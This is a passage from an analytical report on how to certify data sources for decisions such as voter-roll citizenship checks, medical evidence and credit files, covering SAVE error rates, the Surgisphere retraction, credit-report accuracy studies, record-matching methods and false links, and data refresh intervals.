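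The later steps should catch these people, and often do, but the link between step 2 and step 3 is weak. DHS holds the naturalisation records, which are about the best evidence there is. A USCIS employee told Missouri officials, in emails that ProPublica and The Texas Tribune obtained, that SAVE couldn't search some of those records without the voter's DHS number, which staff couldn't always find. A wrong match at step 2 also sends the search to somebody else's file.

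The government may have no up-to-date record for some citizens. Nel, a 29-year-old college administrator, came from South Africa at age 8 and automatically became a citizen at 16 when his parents naturalised, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) reported that he had been voting for almost ten years when he received a notice. USCIS told The Washington Times that this is one of the most common errors, because such children can remain in government databases as green-card holders. Another common error involves people who were born abroad to American parents and never obtained an official record of citizenship. The agency also told PolitiFact that SAVE cannot access some data that could show citizenship.

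The errors therefore fall almost entirely on naturalised citizens. A single error rate for the whole roll would combine a few naturalised voters with the many native-born voters whom the system confirms at step 2, so the approver should ask for a separate rate for naturalised citizens.

### The official accuracy figures

USCIS publishes an accuracy rate for SAVE. In spring 2026 it told Congress that the rate had been 98 percent in 2025, down from 99 percent in 2024, and it lowered its target from 99 to 97 percent. According to The Washington Times, the agency gave no reason for lowering the target but said that cases had become more complex and that it had lost many experienced employees to buyouts.

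Both numbers measure how often employees reached the right answer in step 4, the manual reviews, so they don't apply to the bulk searches. Two percent of 60 million queries would be 1.2 million wrong answers, but the whole system had flagged about 25,000 potential noncitizens by March 2026.

The 98 percent figure can also hide a large share of wrong flags. Suppose analysts review 1,000 people, 950 of them citizens, and make 20 mistakes, each time labelling a citizen a noncitizen. They are 98 percent accurate, but 20 of the 70 people they labelled noncitizens, or 29 percent, are citizens. To know whether anything like this happens, an approver would need the number of manual reviews and their results, as well as the percentage.

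### What election offices found

SAVE flags a tiny share of voters. FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* cites federal figures of 49.5 million registrations checked by January 2026 and about 10,000 people referred to investigators, or 0.02 percent. SAVE flagged 2,724 people when Texas ran its whole roll of more than 18 million, and 403 out of 2.96 million in Louisiana.

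ProPublica and The Texas Tribune collected results from 97 Texas counties that had checked flagged voters against state driver's licence records or written to the voters. Missouri sent in the names of about 6,000 voters it already had doubts about. It received a first list and, after USCIS gained access to passport data, a much shorter one. In Yavapai County, Arizona, Giddens, a local reporter, recorded what happened to 39 voters whom SAVE first flagged as noncitizens.

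| County | Flagged | Later shown to be citizens, or dropped from the list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | 84 | 12 | 14% |
| Potter, Texas | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Moore, Texas | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| Yavapai, Arizona | 39 | 28 | 72% |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |

These shares aren't comparable with each other, and most of them are probably too low. In Denton, for example, 12 of the 84 flagged voters proved that they were citizens. Another 14 had marked on their registration forms that they weren't, but election workers had registered them anyway. The status of the other 58 is unknown. The share of wrong flags is 14 percent if all 58 are noncitizens, 83 percent if they are all citizens, and 46 percent if they split like the 26 whose status the county established. The investigation's overall figure for Texas, "more than 5 percent",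 is also a minimum.

News reports give different counts of how many of the 97 flagged voters in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship to the state's licensing agency. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported 11, while The Washington Times, citing a later filing by the county, reported 65. The error rate is 11 percent by the first count and 67 percent by the second. An approver would have to see the county's list before relying on either.

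Missouri's revised lists also show that a test result applies to only one version of a source. The voters hadn't changed between the first run and the second, but the data behind SAVE had, and four-fifths of the flags in St. Louis County disappeared. If the approver had tested SAVE in October 2025, she would have rejected a system that soon got better, and the next change could as easily make it worse. Adding or removing a major database should end a source's approval, or at least trigger a new test.

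On 7 December 2026, the Bipartisan Policy Center, the Washington think tank where Friedman and Orey work, published the first study to measure the problem across several places with one method. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, reports that in the four jurisdictions with detailed data, at least one in five people SAVE flagged as noncitizens were citizens. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) gives the share as 22 percent.

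Combined with the national count, this gives a rough false-positive rate. SAVE flagged about 200 people per million. If 22 percent of them were citizens, it wrongly flagged about 44 per million, or roughly 0.004 percent. That is better than the top row of the earlier table, but more than one flag in five is still wrong. The estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because four jurisdictions may not represent the country and the true share of wrong flags could well be higher. It does fit the general pattern. Naturalised citizens are about a tenth of eligible voters, so if nearly all the wrong flags fall on them, their false-positive rate is about ten times the average.

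There is no published count of the noncitizens SAVE misses, because election offices followed up only on the people it flagged. Yavapai's wider audit, which also used motor-vehicle records and letters to voters, confirmed 30 noncitizens on a roll of 195,037, according to Declare. SAVE's list of 39 people included 11 of those 30. The totals don't show whether SAVE missed the other 19 or the county found them through another part of the audit.

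### "Cannot confirm" and "is not"

The Department of Justice offers a serious reply to these error rates in its brief to the Supreme Court, arguing that SAVE never identifies anyone as a noncitizen. It only shows a state whether the federal government can confirm a person's citizenship, and prompts the state to ask the person for proof if not. On this view, a flag on a naturalised voter accurately reports a gap in the records. Brian Broderick, who heads the verification division at USCIS, said much the same to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, adding that it was up to states to decide what to do about people whose citizenship the tool couldn't confirm.

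This is a fair description of the software, and it places much of the blame on the states, some of which suspended flagged voters before checking anything. But DHS, which runs SAVE, doesn't stick to it. The Georgia State Election Board's *DHS Report* (2026) relays DHS findings of "2,549 noncitizen registrants" on the state's rolls. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Most noncitizen voters DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (2026) reported that most of these people were applicants whose registration the state was holding while it checked their citizenship. Only about 150 had ever voted, in a state with 8.1 million registered voters. DHS had also referred more than 20,000 names to its investigators by March, according to The Washington Times. A criminal referral is hard to reconcile with the claim that the result is only a gap in the records. Singh (2026), in *Watch Out for False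 Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program*, warns that such misuse could disenfranchise eligible voters and erode trust in elections.

If the reply is right, though, SAVE could be approved for confirming that someone is a citizen but not for concluding that she isn't. Utah's earlier review shows how well the first use can work. State officials compared 2 million voters with driver's licence data and were left with 71,314 people whose status was unclear. SAVE cleared 62,478 of them, about 88 percent, so staff didn't have to check those people by other means. Staff then used other information to confirm that all but 486 of the remaining 8,836 were citizens, so at least 94 percent of the people SAVE couldn't clear were citizens. In January 2026 the state announced that it had confirmed one noncitizen on its roll, who had never voted. The 27 noncitizens were found in a separate, later audit.

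Yavapai County also used SAVE to restore full ballots to many voters whom Arizona had limited to federal races because they hadn't documented their citizenship. Giddens quotes the chairman of the county board, who was very happy with the result. Richer (2026), in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*, expects no profound effect on elections and perhaps a small improvement in the voter rolls. The Bipartisan Policy Center concludes that SAVE performs poorly as the only check on citizenship but is useful as a first screen.

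Approving SAVE only to confirm citizenship would still require running known noncitizens through it and counting how many it confirms as citizens. That approval would not cover identifying dead people on voter rolls. SAVE had also found more than 330,000 of them by March 2026, and those matches need their own sample and error rate.

### Health data and the regulator's test

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for longer, because drug companies increasingly want to support their applications with data that hospitals and insurers already hold. Regulators call this real-world data, as opposed to clinical trial data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks whether such data are "fit for use", which its 2024 guidance *Real-World Data*, on electronic health records and insurance claims, divides into relevance and reliability.

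Data are relevant if they contain the key facts for the question (the patient's treatment, the outcome, and other possible causes of that outcome) and cover enough patients of the right kind. An insurer's claims can show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, but not whether the patient took it. They also stop when the patient changes insurer, so a database can miss side effects that appear later.

Reliability covers accuracy, completeness, provenance and traceability. Provenance is a record of where each item came from and what happened to it on the way. Traceability means an inspector can follow a number in the final analysis back to a particular patient's chart.

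Under the guidance, companies should also validate the definitions they use. If a study counts any claim with a certain billing code as a stroke, the company should compare claims with patients' charts and report how many real strokes the code misses and how many of the coded cases are wrong. Ideally it should check every patient, but it can check a sample where that isn't feasible. These are the same quantities as in the voter calculation, and the same problem arises with a code for a rare disease.

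The FDA requires a company to justify its data source for each study. It keeps no list of good databases, and its guidance expressly endorses no type of source. This requirement is close to the quality duties described earlier, except that a public authority examines the evidence before anyone relies on it. Reviewing each study costs far more per decision than keeping a list would. That is affordable for a few dozen drug applications but impractical for every loan.

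SAVE would do fairly well on traceability, since an analyst can go back to a paper file, but it would fail on completeness for naturalised citizens. Another dataset can have every variable a researcher could want but no verifiable origin.

### Surgisphere

On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a paper by Mehra and colleagues, *Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*. It drew on the records of 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents, which a small American company named Surgisphere said it had collected. In these records, about 18 percent of the patients who received hydroxychloroquine died in hospital, against 9 percent of those who received none of the drugs. Dangerous heart rhythms were also more common among patients on hydroxychloroquine.

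Within days, the World Health Organization responded by pausing the hydroxychloroquine arm of Solidarity, its international trial of Covid treatments. Britain's medicines regulator halted recruitment to other trials, and France withdrew permission to use the drug for Covid outside trials.

Outside researchers soon found figures that couldn't be right. The paper reported 73 deaths in Australian hospitals by 21 April, when the whole country had recorded 67. Surgisphere said it had mistakenly listed an Asian hospital as Australian. More than a hundred scientists signed an open letter asking for the data and the names of the hospitals. Three of the paper's four authors then commissioned an independent review. Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, citing its agreements with clients, and the reviewers withdrew. *The Lancet* retracted the paper on 4 June, the same day the *New England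 Journal of Medicine* retracted another based on the company's data. The World Health Organization had resumed its trial the day before.

The dataset looked highly relevant because it was large, geographically broad and included all the right variables. That is probably why it got past peer reviewers, who weren't in a position to ask for more. Two inexpensive checks would have stopped it. One compares the source's totals with an independent count, as the Australian critics did. The other picks fifty records at random and asks the hospitals concerned to confirm that they exist, and a company that refuses this check fails it.

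Hydroxychloroquine turned out not to work. In RECOVERY, a large British trial that continued through the affair, 27 percent of patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25 percent of those on usual care, a difference well within chance. The paper was roughly right that the drug didn't help, but it had wrongly reported a doubling of deaths, and its dataset was still unverifiable. An approver who tests a source only by whether its conclusions hold up later will sometimes approve a bad one.

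Protecting patients' privacy conflicts with this kind of checking. In December 2025 the FDA announced that, for some medical devices, it would no longer always require identifiable patient-level data. This lets companies use large databases with names and identifying numbers removed, which they could seldom use before. It also makes it harder for an inspector to visit a hospital and check particular patients' records.

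### Error rates in credit files

The best measurement of errors in American credit files still comes from the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) December 2012 *Report to Congress Under Section 319 of the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act*. Researchers recruited 1,001 people and obtained their files from the three national bureaus. A trained helper reviewed the files with each participant, who then disputed any possible errors that could matter to a lender with the bureau. The researchers then had the corrected files rescored.

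Of the 1,001 participants, 26 percent found at least one potentially material error in at least one file. A bureau changed a file after a dispute for 21 percent, and the credit score changed for 13 percent. For about 5 percent, the score rose enough to put them in a better risk tier, the bracket that determines the interest rate. That 5 percent would be some 10 million of the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files.

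The share of people with errors in their files is a quarter by one measure and 5 percent by another, so the figure an approver should use depends on the file's purpose. If the file is used to set interest rates, the 5 percent figure is the closest match because it counts errors that would have changed the outcome. If the file is used to check an address, none of the four figures helps. The FTC's second round of scoring is the part most worth copying because it measures how an error affects the decision.

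All four figures count people with an error in any of their three files, but a lender often looks at only one. For a single bureau, the share of files with an error whose correction would move the person up a tier must be between about 1.7 and 5 percent, depending on how often the same error appears at all three bureaus.

*U.S. Consumer Credit Reports* (2011), an industry-funded study by the Policy and Economic Research Council, found lower rates than the FTC did. Corrections raised the score by 25 points or more for just under 1 percent of files and moved about 0.5 percent to a better tier. The study counted files, whereas the FTC counted people, which explains part of the gap. Consumer Reports found a higher rate in 2021, when 34 percent of nearly 6,000 volunteers who were asked to check their files found at least one error. Most of those errors were in personal details such as names and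 addresses, and people who already suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer.

The FTC's method has limits too. It mostly measures errors that hurt the borrower, because participants had little reason to mention a missed payment that the bureau had failed to record. A lender worried about defaults would also want to know about errors that help the borrower. A changed file doesn't prove there was an error, because a bureau must delete an entry it can't verify in time, even if the entry is true. Some errors may also have gone uncorrected. In 2015 the FTC went back to 121 participants with unresolved disputes, and nearly 70 percent still believed that their files were wrong.

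An approver who required error-free files could not approve any bureau. She could require each bureau to repeat the FTC's exercise every few years on a random sample of its own files, chosen by someone else, and publish the share of people whose price or approval would have changed if the errors were corrected. She could also check the same files against lenders' ledgers to find missed payments that borrowers don't report. Dana's $3,000 debt would count in such a test if removing it lowered her estimated risk of default from 8 percent to below the lender's 6 percent cutoff. If removing it only lowered the estimate to 7 percent, the file would still be wrong, but the lender would still refuse her.

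## Matching approved records to the right person

A credit bureau can pass every accuracy test and still send a lender the wrong person's file. Those tests check whether a record is true of the person it describes. Record matching determines whether that person is the loan applicant, and it happens again with every query, often in software that the approver has never examined.

Matching would be easy if every database used the same number for each person. In the United States, the Social Security number is the closest thing to such a number, but states leave it out of public voter files, and some hospitals keep it out of their matching software to protect patients' privacy. So matching software mostly compares names, birth dates and addresses, which people share, change and misspell.

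A false link attaches a stranger's record to Dana, who may then lose the loan over a debt she never had. A missed link leaves out her own record, and a lender may refuse her because it sees no credit history. Most changes that reduce one of these errors increase the other.

### Exact and looser matching

Exact matching links two records only if the chosen fields are identical. It is easy to audit and, with enough fields, rarely links records that belong to different people. But it misses correct links when a clerk has mistyped a name. *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, a review of matching methods, describes how Georgia's "exact match" law could put a voter's registration on hold over a typing error or a variant spelling. It also cites research showing that the law could mainly affect non-white voters.

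Looser matching allows certain differences between records. The software may accept names that sound alike, or spellings whose similarity score passes a set cutoff. In *Novel linkage approach to join community-acquired and national data*, exact agreement on three fields linked at least 84 percent of medical images to the right patient record. Looser rules raised that to 99 percent, with no false links when compared with matching by hand. But the researchers had designed the rules around the habits of particular medical practices, and a practice's patient list contains few people who could be mistaken for one another. The same tolerance could do much more damage in a national credit file.

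### Probabilistic matching

The standard probabilistic method, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969, scores a pair of records by comparing them field by field. For each field, *m* is the probability that the records agree if they belong to the same person, and *u* is the probability that they agree if they belong to different people. Agreement adds log(*m*/*u*) to the pair's score, and disagreement adds log((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative.

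Suppose a system compares only surnames and birth dates. Two records of the same person have the same surname 95 percent of the time, because some people change their names when they marry and clerks make mistakes. Records of two different people have the same surname one time in 1,000. For birth dates, the figures are 97 percent and one in 18,250, the number of days in 50 years. If the match score uses base-2 logarithms, each extra point doubles the odds of a match.

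| Result of the comparison | Surname | Birth date | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree | +9.9 | +14.1 | +24.0 |
| Only the birth date agrees | −4.3 | +14.1 | +9.8 |
| Only the surname agrees | +9.9 | −5.1 | +4.8 |
| Neither agrees | −4.3 | −5.1 | −9.4 |

A weight of 24 multiplies the odds of a match by about 17 million, but whether that is enough depends on the size of the list. If a bureau holds 200 million files and one of them is Dana's, the odds that any given file is hers start at one to 200 million. After surname and birth date both agree, the odds are still about 12 to one against. Counting people gives about the same answer: about 200,000 strangers share her surname, and about 11 of them also share her birth date. On a clinic's list of 10,000 patients, the same weight makes the odds roughly 1,700 to one in favour. An approver who accepts a matching score without asking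 how many records were searched is making another form of the base-rate mistake.

The system then links pairs above an upper cutoff, rejects pairs below a lower one and leaves those in between as possible links for a person to examine. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls the choice of cutoffs subjective. Analysts choose them by reading sample pairs or measuring the errors at different settings.

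The software estimates *m* and *u* from the data, so nobody has to label examples beforehand. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) names fastLink and Splink as the most widely used programs, and newer tools have language models label the training examples. *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026) simulates a population count made entirely from registers, using Splink, and notes that the older Fellegi–Sunter method still generally does best in comparisons. It also says that German official statistics customarily set up matching to minimise false links, which is a policy choice rather than a feature of the software.

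The method's weak point is its assumption that fields agree or disagree independently of one another. Twins share a surname, a birth date and often an address, so the software can treat these related matches as three separate pieces of evidence that their records belong to the same person.

### How often strangers share a name and a birth date

Among 1,000 people with the same first and last name, whose birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years (about 18,262 days), about 27 pairs will share a full birth date by chance. The 1,000 people form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and each pair has one chance in 18,262 of sharing a date. In general, *n* people and *d* equally likely dates give an expected *n*(*n* − 1) / (2*d*) matching pairs.

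A group of 1,000 namesakes produces about 27 pairs who share a birth date, even though there are 18,262 possible dates, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group. A group of 2,000 would produce about 109. Each member of the original group has about a one in 18 chance of sharing her birth date with at least one namesake. If the records also hold the last four digits of the Social Security number, a chance match becomes 10,000 times rarer, and the expected number of pairs falls from 27 to 0.003.

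Different people share a name and date of birth more often than they would if birth dates were random. First names go in and out of fashion, so people with the same name tend to be close in age, and some names are more common in certain months (many women named June were born in June). Data entry also creates false matches. In a national file of Americans who voted in 2012, 14 percent of the records had a birthday on the first of a month, more than four times the expected share. Election officials sometimes enter such a date when they don't know the real one, so two records can have the same birth date only because both lack the real one.

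### Double voting and Crosscheck

The 2012 file comes from a study of double voting, the crime of casting two ballots in the same election. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, wanted to know how many of the apparent double votes were really two people. They grouped the records by first name, last name and birth year. In each group they counted the pairs with the same birthday and subtracted the number expected by chance. If *M* is the number of matching pairs, *P* the number of all possible pairs and *q* the chance that two strangers in the group share a birthday, the estimate is

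double votes = (*M* − *Pq*) / (1 − *q*).

Removing suspect birth dates and seven states with poor records left about 104 million vote records. These contained 763,133 pairs that matched on name and full birth date. By the method's estimate, about 21,700 of these pairs were double votes and the other 97 percent were coincidences. Scaled up to the whole electorate, this estimate is one double vote for every 4,000 voters.

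Even that estimate of double voting is probably too high. If clerks wrongly marked 1.3 percent of unused registrations as having voted, those mistakes would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. The researchers compared paper poll books with electronic records in Philadelphia and found an error rate of about 1 percent, although one city isn't enough to establish a national rate.

The Interstate Crosscheck Program, a now-defunct consortium of states, matched voter rolls on first name, last name and birth date and sent each state a list of possible duplicates. In 2013 it advertised almost 1.4 million "potential duplicate voters" in 15 states. Goel and colleagues obtained the list that Iowa received before the 2012 election, which marked whether the last four digits of the Social Security numbers in each pair agreed. In 65 percent of the 100,140 pairs, at least one record lacked these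 digits. The table covers the pairs in which both records had them.

| Iowa pairs with known digits, 2012 | Digits match (almost certainly one person) | Digits differ (almost certainly two people) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 |
| Both registrations voted | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the earlier registration voted | 2,542 | 1,678 |

About a quarter of these pairs were false links, but 99.5 percent of the pairs that looked like double votes were false. Someone who has moved usually votes in only one place, while two different people may each vote, so a search for pairs with two votes mostly finds different people. The false-link rate for a whole list can therefore be far lower than the rate among the cases officials act on.

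Crosscheck advised states to cancel the older registration when the digits matched and the middle names were consistent. Following this advice for Iowa's pairs would have put 2,542 legitimate votes at risk to stop 7 double votes, or more than 300 for each one. Each of those pairs almost certainly did belong to one person. The mistake was to assume that the older registration was the abandoned one, when some states never update the date and some people move back to a former address. Under Indiana's law, local officials were to cancel a registration based only on a matching name and birth date and an earlier registration date. Applied to Iowa's pairs, that rule would also have affected the strangers in the right-hand column, putting about 800 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote stopped.

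These pairs come from one state's list and have known digits, and double voting may be more common elsewhere. If it were ten times as common, following Crosscheck's advice would still have put about 36 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote stopped. A federal appeals court blocked Indiana from using Crosscheck's data to remove voters immediately.

Officials still present unchecked matches to the public as findings. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced that more than 250,000 noncitizens were registered to vote in four states. A fact-check by Jacobson and Sherman (2026) found no published method. An elections expert who attended a White House briefing told reporters that an official there described a comparison with commercial data, which lacks Social Security and driver's licence numbers. Florida's 2012 list of potential noncitizens shrank from about 180,000 names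 to 85 after officials checked it.

### Wisconsin's suspected movers

The Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a nonprofit run by its member states, matches records more carefully than Crosscheck did. It compares voter rolls with motor-vehicle records, other states' rolls and the postal service's change-of-address file. In October 2017 it told Wisconsin that 341,855 registered voters might have moved. The state sent each a postcard, and 6,153 wrote back to say they hadn't moved. Wisconsin took the remaining 335,702 off the rolls.

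After some of these people turned up to vote in a February 2018 primary, the state restored 12,133 registrations whose data looked doubtful. It listed the rest in separate poll books, so that anyone who still lived at the old address could sign and vote. For *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*, Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021) collected these books from a random sample of precincts and compared them with the state's voter file from before and after the 2018 elections.

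At least 4 percent of the suspected movers voted at the address that ERIC had flagged as out of date. The true error rate could be higher, because this figure leaves out people who hadn't moved but didn't vote. Among suspected movers who voted anywhere in Wisconsin that year, about 9 percent did so at the flagged address, which probably overstates the error rate because people who moved are harder to track. Minority registrants were more than twice as likely as white registrants to have been wrongly flagged.

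Some of these errors were false links to a different person. In others the link was right, but the voter had registered a car at an address that wasn't home, such as a business, a holiday house or a child's college. A different spelling of the same street could also look like a move. A test of matching software would not have caught these address errors, so the check has to cover the inference from the record as well as the link.

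Applied to the whole list, 4 percent is about 13,000 voters, twice as many as returned the postcard to say they hadn't moved. Some recipients took it for junk mail. An election office that treats a missing reply as confirmation that a voter has moved will miss most of the mistakes the postcard is meant to catch.

Huber and colleagues had to use poll books because ERIC's membership agreement bars states from disclosing its lists, partly to comply with a federal law on drivers' privacy. An approver would need the right to inspect such data directly.

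### TransUnion and the sanctions list

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps a list of people, including terrorists and drug traffickers, with whom Americans generally may not do business. Almost any approver would accept this list as a source. In 2002 TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, began selling lenders an alert for applicants whose names were on the list. A vendor's software compared only first and last names.

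In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer in California. His credit report carried an alert on the first page, and a salesman told him he was on a terrorist list. According to the Ninth Circuit's appeals ruling in his lawsuit, *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), the report gave Ramirez's birth year as 1976 and printed the birth dates of the two listed men, one from 1951 and the other from the 1960s. The salesman still refused to look into it, and Ramirez's wife bought the car in her own name.

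TransUnion already used a stricter rule for tax liens and bankruptcies, which required at least one identifier besides the name. Another customer, Sandra Cortez, had won a similar case, and in 2010 an appeals court pointed out that the company could have compared birth dates. Treasury officials wrote to complain that the product lacked "rudimentary checks". TransUnion responded by changing "match" to "potential match" and requiring names to be identical. It had previously accepted pairs such as "Cortez" and "Cortes".

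The second change cut the false-positive rate from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. At that rate, about 5,000 people in every million credit checks are still wrongly flagged, and almost nobody who applies for a car loan is on the list. TransUnion couldn't show that any alert it had sold was correct.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had requested their files in the first seven months of 2011 and received the same confusing letters he had. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which the Ninth Circuit reduced to about $40 million. The Supreme Court held 5–4 in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to a business during that period could sue over the matching. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but the Court compared an alert that was never sent to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer.

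The Court rejected the defence that "potential match" was technically true, because being labelled a potential terrorist does much the same harm as being labelled a terrorist. But under this ruling most people can't use a federal damages suit to correct a false link before it reaches someone who acts on it, so whoever supervises the matching has to correct it.

Errors from name-only matching also affect some groups more than others. In a brief supporting Ramirez, the UC Berkeley Center for Consumer Law and Economic Justice (2021) and two other groups cited census figures showing that 26 surnames cover a quarter of the Hispanic population of the United States. Hispanic names are also very common on the sanctions list. Because chance matches grow with the square of the number of people who share a name, people with common surnames get far more than their share of false links, even if the software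 treats every name alike.

### Error rates in patient matching

*Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system* (Bell, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of matching patient records between hospitals. It examined 849,157 UCLA Health patients whose records the hospital's software, Care Everywhere, had looked for at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system five miles away. Care Everywhere adds up points for agreement on 12 identifiers, not including the Social Security number. The other method was a commercial machine-learning tool from Datavant. Each hospital first turns its identifiers into scrambled codes that nobody can reverse, so the tool can compare Social Security numbers without seeing them. Two reviewers then checked 200 patients from each of six groups in which the methods disagreed or only partly agreed.

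| Method | Share of links that were correct | Share of known matches found |
|---|---|---|
| Care Everywhere | 99.6% | 61.5% |
| Datavant, strict setting | 100% | 30.6% |
| Datavant, middle setting | 99.4% | 92.2% |
| Datavant, permissive setting | 98.7% | 96.8% |

About one in 240 of Care Everywhere's links attached a patient to somebody else's record, and it missed more than a third of the known matches. The last column overstates every method's performance because the known matches are only those found by Care Everywhere or by Datavant's permissive setting, which leaves out any that both missed. The false links mostly involved twins, or people with similar common names and the same birth date.

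Loosening the cutoff from the middle setting to the permissive one added 13,380 links, of which about 1,800 were wrong. That is more than one in eight, compared with one in 170 at the middle setting. The permissive setting still looks nearly as good on average, so an approver who sees only the overall rate can't tell that the added links are this bad.

Matching accuracy also depends on whose records are being matched. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared a Fellegi–Sunter system with manual decisions on 62,000 pairs, using four sets of Indiana health data. The system found 70 to 97 percent of true matches, depending on the age group and dataset. Much of the variation came from differences between the datasets, and performance was least stable where fields were missing or contradictory.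 Matching therefore tends to be worst for the groups with the most incomplete records.

### What the rule should require

A certified-source requirement should set a minimum for identifiers. The simplest version is a fixed list, such as full name, full birth date and either an address or part of an official number. A fixed list is easy to audit, but it sets the same requirement for a woman with 1,000 namesakes as for a woman with ten. A better test would limit the number of strangers in the source expected to match on every field compared. If the limit were 0.001, name and birth date would be enough for the woman with ten namesakes, but the woman with 1,000 would need another identifier. This test requires tables of how common names are, which large bureaus can compile from their own files. Under either version, placeholder dates should count as missing.

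Using more identifiers means sharing more sensitive data, which is a fair objection. Scrambled codes like Datavant's partly address it, but they don't help when the source never recorded the number, as in two-thirds of Iowa's pairs. In that case, a deployer should ask the person or leave the record out of the decision.

The rule should also require a false-link rate measured on a random sample of accepted links in each score band, with extra checks near the cutoff. The links should be checked against evidence independent of the software. Rates by group are harder to get. In one of Barboi and colleagues' datasets, race was missing from 62 percent of records and ethnicity from 84 percent. Deployers without race and ethnicity data can at least report separate rates for people with common and rare surnames, since every record has a surname. Each group also needs a large sample because, as with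 voter checks, finding no errors only gives an upper limit on the error rate.

Weak links between a record and a person should go to a human reviewer before anyone else sees them. The car salesman had the conflicting birth dates printed in front of him, but he had no duty or reason to compare them. Reviewers with that duty are reliable, though not perfect. In the Indiana study, two reviewers working independently agreed on 96 percent of pairs, and a third settled the rest.

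*Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026) proposes choosing which links to review by considering all the candidates for a person together, along with the possibility that none is right. Suppose the system estimates a 48 percent chance that one file is Dana's, a 47 percent chance that another is, and a 5 percent chance that there is no match. One of the two files is then 95 percent likely to be hers, but each is almost as likely as the other. A system that takes the best candidate in such cases would be wrong about half the time, so a near tie should always go to review.

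Stricter matching will leave more people's records unfound. If a lender's software performed like Care Everywhere, it would miss the files of more than a third of the applicants who have them. The rule should therefore forbid deployers from treating "no match found" as evidence that a person has no credit history, no diagnosis or no citizenship.

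## Keeping approved data current and planning for a source that fails

A credit bureau can pass its accuracy test in January and send a lender the correct person's file in November, and the lender can still refuse Dana a loan because her file still shows a $3,000 debt she paid off in the spring. How often a source needs updating depends mostly on how fast its facts change.

### Calculating a refresh interval

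Suppose 10 percent of the people in an address file move each year, spread evenly over the months. If the keeper refreshes the file once a year, the share of wrong addresses rises from near zero to about 10 percent between refreshes and averages about 5 percent. With a monthly refresh, it peaks at about 0.8 percent and averages about 0.4 percent.

If *r* is the share of records that change in a year and *T* is the refresh interval in years, then

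average share out of date = *rT*/2.

The formula slightly overstates the problem when facts change very quickly, but it is close enough for setting a rule. A bigger weakness is that it assumes the source learns of each change immediately. The Government of Canada's *Guidance on Data Quality* (2024) defines timeliness as the time between the end of the period that data describe and the moment when users can get them. If that delay averages *L* years, the formula becomes

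average share out of date = *r*(*T*/2 + *L*).

The table applies it to the address file.

| Refresh interval | Out of date, no delay | Out of date, 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| Quarterly | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Monthly | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Weekly | 0.1% | 0.9% |

With a 30-day delay, going from monthly to weekly refreshes only reduces the share from 1.2 to 0.9 percent. Keeping monthly refreshes and cutting the delay to a week would reduce it to 0.6 percent.

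An approver can also choose the share of outdated records she will accept, *s*, and solve for the refresh interval, *T* = 2(*s*/*r* − *L*). To keep outdated addresses to 1 percent with a 30-day delay, the keeper has to refresh the file about every 13 days. If the delay is longer than about 36 days, no refresh interval can meet the 1 percent limit.

An average rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a third of the people in the file are renters, who move at 20 percent a year, and the rest are owners, who move at 5 percent. The overall rate is still 10 percent, but with a yearly refresh, an average of 10 percent of renters' addresses are out of date over the year, against 2.5 percent of owners'. An approver who cares about renters should base the refresh interval on their rate.

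Refreshing the data also doesn't pick up changes that nobody reports to the source. If one in ten people move each year and three in ten of those never report it, another 3 percent of the addresses become wrong each year and stay wrong, however often the keeper reloads the file. Many of SAVE's false flags come from citizenship records that are out of date because the change was never reported.

For this reason, "refreshed monthly" is a weak legal standard. A better rule limits how old a fact can be when the decision is made, so each record needs the date somebody last confirmed it. The rule can also require a fresh check of any item that would cause a decision to go against the person. Before refusing Dana, the lender would have to ask the creditor whether she still owes the $3,000. That takes one query per refusal, far less work than refreshing 200 million files more often.

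### India's credit bureaus

India has shortened its credit reporting interval twice in quick succession. Lenders used to report to credit bureaus monthly, but from January 2025 they had to report every fortnight. In the press release *RBI issues Amendment Directions to amend Credit Information Reporting Directions, 2025* (2025), the central bank said it was shortening the interval again because lenders were relying more on credit reports, so the reports had to contain more recent information.

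The Reserve Bank of India's (2025) directions for commercial banks took effect on 1 July 2026, alongside parallel directions for other kinds of lender. A bank must now report its accounts as they stood on the 9th, 16th, 23rd and last day of each month. For the first three dates, it sends only accounts that are new, closed, changed by the borrower or overdue, within four days. For the last day, it sends the full file by the 5th of the next month.

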